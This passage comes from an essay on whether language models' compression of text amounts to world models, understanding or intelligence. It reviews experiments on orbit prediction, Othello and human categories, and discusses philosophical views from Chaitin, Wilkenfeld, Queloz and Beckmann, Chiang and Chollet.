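The network trained on random walks partly supports the round-earth argument. It distinguished places almost perfectly, and when the researchers imposed a detour at half of all steps, it still reached 93% of its destinations. It was trained on more text than the others, but also on a much greater variety of routes. The network trained on varying traffic had just as many weights and did poorly, so network size alone doesn't explain the difference.

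Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in Othello when they tested two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial games. Both did well on the usual tests, but only the second treated the same position consistently and coped with unexpected moves. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games cover a narrow range of positions.

This fits the claim that a broad corpus makes a shared model more useful. Whether ordinary text is broad enough depends on the subject. People describe the effects of the earth's shape in many ways, but the journeys they report are mostly ones that somebody had a reason to make, like taxi rides.

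### Orbits without gravity

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

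By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force for the planets of our own solar system, giving it the correct value at 1% of the points, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of these predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the program instead used predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

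The result is less damaging to claim C than it sounds, because orbits like these can be predicted without any notion of force. The researchers generated them by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time, and left out the planets' pull on one another. Once a network has learned the ellipse and the timing, a law of force would save no more bits, so the network could compress this corpus well without finding Newton's law. If the planets had noticeably disturbed each other's orbits, as Neptune does with Uranus, the ellipses would have needed corrections, and a law of gravity could have replaced those corrections.

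The test also required the network to predict the force on a planet, which is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers partly addressed this problem. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses and leaves only direction and distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and its predictions led to the formula F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, which is still wrong. So the network failed to apply the inverse-square rule even where it needed only distance.

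Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network uses different rules of thumb for different tasks. Their Othello experiments suggest what these rules look like. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board for its original training task.

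Such a partial model can still be useful for other tasks. The researchers gave Othello networks the new task of deciding which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer pretrained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights, and it also did better on two other questions about the board. Yet on the study's main measure, which tests whether a network extends arbitrary new labels according to the state of the board, the pretrained transformer did no better than the one that started from random weights. A network can therefore score low on this measure and still have learned something useful about the board.

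### The same picture from different parts

Training can also produce a network with perfect output but a needlessly complicated internal structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that several separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, and "entangled" means that changing one thing affects others that should be independent. A fractured model of the earth might use one rule for flight times and an unrelated one for time zones, so learning more about one would not improve the other.

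Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull, drawn by a small network that takes the coordinates of each point and returns its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had produced one such network by repeatedly choosing images they liked, while a program randomly changed the networks behind them. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull.

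The two networks produce identical-looking pictures in different ways. The Picbreeder network represents the left and right sides together from an early stage, and changing a single weight can alter the width of the mouth while keeping the skull intact. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing the weights distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

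*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the general point in terms of interventions. Two representations can give the same predictions for all the observed data but different predictions about what would happen if something changed. The loss, which leaves out L(M), is the same for the skull network that uses symmetry and the one that doesn't.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues call the skull a toy domain, and the second network learned only one picture, with every point available during training, so it never had to apply symmetry to anything new. A language model trains on far more text than it can memorise, so reusing a rule can lower its loss by freeing weights for other things. The first network was also shaped by people on Picbreeder, who kept choosing images that changed in interesting ways, and this may have favoured networks whose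 parts could vary separately.

### Tests of large language models

Some evidence suggests that language models are fragmented too. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three, although the sum is the same. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but they argue that the fragmentation may remain even when the errors disappear. If so, researchers can't rule it out from better answers alone and would have to look inside the models.

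Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study tested eight larger models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clues that allowed exactly the same arrangements. It accepted the same further statements after both clues in only 21% of cases. The best model on this test, a version of Qwen1.5 with 110 billion weights, did so in 53%.

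The 2025 study included a small test of the force law on three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which had certainly read about Newton's law. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of those positions, without revealing that these ten values were forces. The models had to fill in the other 440 values.

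This task is solvable because the masses within one system don't change, so each force multiplied by the squared distance gives the same constant, and ten examples are more than enough to find it. Most of the models' predictions were still poor. Evidently, these models can know a law from text without recognising when it applies. The test covered only five systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

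### Compression and human categories

Shorter descriptions could also discard distinctions that people find useful. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss in more than 40 models. They used classic psychology experiments in which people had judged how well 1,049 items fitted into 34 categories. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example.

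The researchers grouped the items by the similarity of their representations in each model. These groups matched the human categories much better than chance, with an average score of about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million weights in the version they tested, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. However, an item's similarity to its category name was a poor guide to how typical people rated it, with a correlation below 0.2 for most models.

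To compare how efficiently people and models group things, Shani and colleagues calculated

L = complexity + average squared distance from the centre of the group

Complexity measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. For ten groups of equal size, it is log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. The distance measures how much the items in a group differ in the model's own representations. A lower L means a more efficient grouping. The models' groups always had a lower L than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively at the expense of meaning, while people keep less efficient categories because those categories are more flexible.

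The comparison strongly favours the models because the researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, which chooses groups to reduce the squared distance in the formula. People did not form their categories to fit a language model's internal representations, so the higher L of human categories is unsurprising. The weak match with typicality is better evidence that models lose some of the structure in human concepts, although it depends on treating similarity to a category's name as a measure of typicality.

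Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, among 13 models (r = −0.20). With so few models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 to be significant. The result doesn't contradict the close relationship that Huang and colleagues found between text compression and test scores, because L measures how neatly a list of words falls into groups, not how well a model compresses text.

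## Whether compression amounts to understanding or intelligence

Shani and colleagues assume that a model can compress well and still miss part of what people understand. Some mathematicians and philosophers would reject that assumption, because they think understanding is compression. On this identity view, whatever compresses a subject well understands it, and nothing can understand a subject without compressing it. A weaker view is that compression helps to explain how a person or machine comes to understand something.

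### The case for identity

Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates facts. He starts from a problem that Leibniz raised in 1686. An equation can be found to fit any finite set of points, even points scattered at random, so finding one explains nothing. Similarly, any set of facts can be printed out by a program as long as the facts themselves. Chaitin therefore holds that a theory explains the facts only if it is shorter than they are, and that the shorter the theory is, the better one understands them.

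Chaitin accepts that people understood things before computers, but says they couldn't measure how well. Even his measure can't in general show that nothing is left to understand, because nobody can prove that a description is the shortest.

*Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) builds on Chaitin's view that a better model explains more with less. Zenil is also the first author of the 2026 paper arguing that language models are not Solomonoff predictors. One can therefore accept that compression is comprehension and still doubt that training a language model produces the right kind of compression.

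The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued, in a line quoted by Queloz and Beckmann, that "whatever you can predict you can compress", because there is no need to store it separately. In his claim about the "hidden secrets" in text, Sutskever reasons in the opposite direction, from good compression to a grasp of what produced the text.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, connect compression with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A compressor that does extremely well on a very large collection of conversations must have accurate probabilities for what a person might say next at each point. A machine fails the test by saying something a person would be unlikely to say, so one that draws its replies from those probabilities should pass.

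The argument is convincing for a perfect compressor but less so for a very good one, because code length is an average. A model with an excellent average can still do badly on subjects that people rarely discuss, and a judge can steer the conversation towards them. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English text at about 1 bit per character, while the best compressors of 2007 needed about 1.5. Llama 2 compresses English fiction to about 10% of its size, or roughly 0.8 bits per character. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but few people would conclude from the lower figure that Llama 2 understands fiction better than they do.

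The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that even passing the Turing test would not establish intelligence, because a machine could in principle look up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter mention a proposal by David Dowe to rule out such a machine by also requiring a compressed representation of the subject. At 1 bit per character, a 1,000-character conversation can go roughly 2^1,000 plausible ways, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any machine that could exist must therefore use regularities instead of a complete table. This is a good argument that compression is necessary in practice, but it doesn't establish which regularities a machine needs to find.

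### Reconstructing a proof

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defends the identity view with an example from his teaching. Just before an exam, his students may recite more facts about logic than he can, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. He still understands logic better, because he can reconstruct the proof from a few rules and strategies. When Wilkenfeld was a student, a classmate memorised an entire proof for an exam, and forgetting a single step would have left the classmate lost.

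In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld proposes that one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter mental description. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, when Wilkenfeld is late home because a meeting ran long, his six-year-old daughter knows why. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, understands his lateness better because she can work out what probably delayed this one and how he felt.

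This definition is hard to use in support of claim C because it includes the word "accurate". With the word included, a description must be both short and accurate to count as understanding, so accuracy is a separate requirement and doesn't follow from brevity. Wilkenfeld is willing to drop the word if there are other arguments against it. But under the definition without it, Ptolemy's followers would have understood the planets almost as well as Copernicus did, since their description was almost as short.

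Wilkenfeld also denies that every kind of compression improves understanding. Someone could shorten a proof by noticing a run of similar symbols and still not follow the argument. He replies that his definition is about people, who would hardly ever store a proof that way. This reply is reasonable for a theory of human understanding, but it makes the theory hard to apply to language models, which may well exploit such patterns.

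### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann raise a similar difficulty with an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler condensed the records into three laws. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating its recurring words. Both methods compress the catalogue, but only Kepler's laws help calculate where Venus will be next month.

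The stenographer might even save more bits. Suppose each entry takes 400 bits, of which 360 are words and 40 give the planet's position. Shorthand might cut the words to 60 bits, saving 300, while Kepler's laws might cut the position to 15 bits, saving 25. The stenographer has then saved twelve times as much without learning any astronomy. A defender of the identity view can fairly reply that only the positions should count, but someone has to decide which data matter on grounds other than code length.

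Queloz and Beckmann begin their own account with why people need the concept of understanding. People have to decide whom to trust and learn from. Checking a doctor's record takes effort, and the record mostly covers routine cases. It is quicker to ask the doctor for an explanation, or to ask what would happen if the patient's symptoms were different. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that the concept developed as a shortcut for identifying robust competence, the ability to keep succeeding when conditions change.

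Their second thesis is that such questions test for a mental model of how a subject's parts are connected. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic also knows that the radiator cools the engine fluid and that a faulty thermostat can stop it from circulating, and so can predict which repair will work. Such a model makes events predictable, which also makes records of them compressible. Compression is therefore a by-product of understanding, or in their words its "representational shadow".

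This reverses the order of explanation. On the identity view, Kepler understood the planets because he had compressed the records. According to Queloz and Beckmann, he could compress the records because he had a model of how planets move. The stenographer also has a model, but of Brahe's notation. *Compressing Graphs*, an article in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, also combines connections with compression by proposing that the content of understanding has the form of a compressible graph.

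The third thesis explains why human understanding often takes the form of a few principles. Limited memory favours models small enough to use, but it doesn't require anything as neat as three laws. People also have to demonstrate their understanding to earn trust and to teach students, and a few general principles make both easier.

Queloz and Beckmann express the trade-off as choosing a model M that minimises

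L(D|M) + λL(M)

where λ sets how much the length of the model matters. If λ is 1, this is the minimum description length principle. For example, suppose a simple model takes 1,000 bits and leaves 10,000 bits of data to encode, while a complicated one takes 8,000 bits and leaves 4,000. With λ at 1, the simple model wins by 11,000 to 12,000. With λ at 0.5, the complicated one wins by 8,000 to 10,500.

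The loss in pretraining leaves out L(M), which amounts to setting λ to zero. Queloz and Beckmann expect a system trained this way to have what they call opaque understanding, meaning that it predicts accurately but its model is too complicated to explain or teach. They think many neural networks and large climate models are like this. Nobody requires a network to justify its internal calculations or teach them to a student, so there is no reason for training to make them simple.

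Opaque understanding is hard to distinguish from a large collection of special rules, because neither reduces to a few principles. The network that predicted orbits but failed to apply Newton's law could be an example of either. Queloz and Beckmann suggest looking at how a system handles difficult new cases and hypothetical changes, and whether its errors follow a pattern. Patterned errors are evidence that a system has a model, but the model may be wrong, like that of a pupil who forgets to carry the one in every sum.

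### Objections to the by-product view

Queloz and Beckmann argue that compression always involves sensitivity to some structure, but that the same data can be compressed using very different structures. A zip program seems to show that compression doesn't require understanding, since it compresses a text without understanding what the text is about. They reply that it still detects repeated strings and common symbols, which is why Delétang and colleagues could use gzip to generate crude images. For language models, Queloz and Beckmann think the question is whether the structure the models use belongs to the world or only to the text. They add that structure in text can be deep, since grammar goes well beyond which words tend to occur together.

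According to this reply, any compressor does have at least a slight grasp of something, but the amount of compression doesn't show what it has grasped. The flat-earth example involves the same uncertainty, because a model can save bits by learning either about the earth or about what people say about it.

Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, concerns logic. One can define "and", "or", "not" and the other usual operators using a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". This makes the vocabulary as small as possible, but the formulas become hard to follow. "A or B", for example, becomes

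(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

Queloz and Beckmann reply that the Sheffer stroke shortens the model but lengthens the description of ordinary reasoning, so it saves nothing overall. They add that for someone who studies logic itself, discovering that one symbol is enough is a real advance. Wilkenfeld answers that most people could use such a system only by brute memorisation.

The claim about length is doubtful. A short list of definitions would let anyone write the long formulas in their usual form, so the total lengths of the two systems need not differ much. The Sheffer stroke is hard to use because people have to translate it as they reason, and code length doesn't measure that effort. Both replies also appeal to human limits, and that argument is more convincing.

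Some philosophers argue that compression isn't necessary for understanding. Aristotle thought that a person with practical wisdom judges particular situations well without applying explicit rules. Queloz and Beckmann answer that a mental model can be tacit, like a chess grandmaster's sense of a position. A wise person doesn't store every detail of every past dilemma, and the ability to handle new ones suggests some compression. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that compression is necessary hard to test, because any skill that carries over to new cases counts as evidence of compression.

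### A blurry copy of the web

In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the text on the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail. Lee's *How Comprssionists Think (2)* summarises Chiang's comparison with some Xerox photocopiers that occasionally changed the numbers in a document. To save space, the machines treated similar shapes as identical, so they could confuse an 8 with a 6. In the same way, a chatbot might replace a lost detail with a plausible but false one.

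Chiang thinks ChatGPT's answers look original because it compresses the text it was trained on and doesn't store the exact words, but he does not think the answers show any real ability to reason. He therefore denies that compression is sufficient for understanding.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) replies that compression may be how a model forms its representations. Yetman counts an internal state as a representation of something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, this use enables behaviour that holds up when conditions change, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A JPEG file carries information about a scene but doesn't use it, so comparing a model to a JPEG leaves out the use of information, which matters most on this definition.

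Yetman's evidence includes a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The model scored 36% when they systematically changed all the pairs, so that each code had a different name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. The model could produce this pattern by representing how colours relate to one another, but not by memorising a list of colour codes.

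Yetman takes no position on whether language models understand anything, or on whether they represent the world or only features of text. The reply therefore supports compression as an explanation of how representations arise, but not the claim that compression is sufficient for understanding.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. A compressor that has stopped learning could achieve a very short code length and still have very little intelligence in this sense.

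Code length can measure how efficiently a system learns if it includes the bits used during learning, as a prequential code does. Suppose two systems answer 100 questions, where each question has ten possible answers and a hidden rule determines the correct one. Until a system finds the rule, each answer takes log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. A system that finds it after 5 questions uses about 17 bits in total, and one that finds it after 50 uses about 166. Both end with zero loss, but the faster learner has the shorter total code.

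This works for a small new task but not for pretraining as a whole, where slow early learning makes a negligible difference. Huang and colleagues found that compression correlates with benchmark scores, but this doesn't answer Chollet's objection either, because benchmarks mostly measure skills that models already have.

Chollet's objection shows that compressing familiar text well isn't sufficient for intelligence, but not that compression is unnecessary or explains nothing. His own formal measure uses program lengths to determine how far a new task goes beyond what a system could have learned in training.

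### Choosing what to do

A compressor predicts what will happen, but an intelligent agent also has to act. Legg and Hutter criticise tests that require only predictions, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". In a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

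intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

For each computable environment μ, V is the agent's expected total reward there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter that adds decision-making to Solomonoff's method of prediction. It predicts the rewards from each possible course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected total. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it is uncomputable.

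Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. Over the first two turns, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent could know these rules and predict every reward correctly, but it will rest forever if it considers only the next reward.

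Good prediction is therefore not sufficient for intelligence in this sense. The definition doesn't make compression necessary either, because it places no limits on how an agent works internally. Compression is still a large part of the explanation, since AIXI's predictions come from an ideal compressor.

A rule for choosing the best action can be very hard to carry out, even if it takes only a line to write down. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 ways to act over the next 20 steps, so any real agent needs a way to search them selectively. This weakens one possible defense of claim B, which is that prediction is the difficult part.

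Compression also doesn't determine what an agent should aim for. AIXI's rewards come from its environment, and a model that predicts a beginner's chess moves well will predict the blunders too. Schmidhuber proposed in 2008 that an agent could reward itself for finding data that help it compress better. Such an agent would have a reason to explore, but it would need another goal to try to win at chess.
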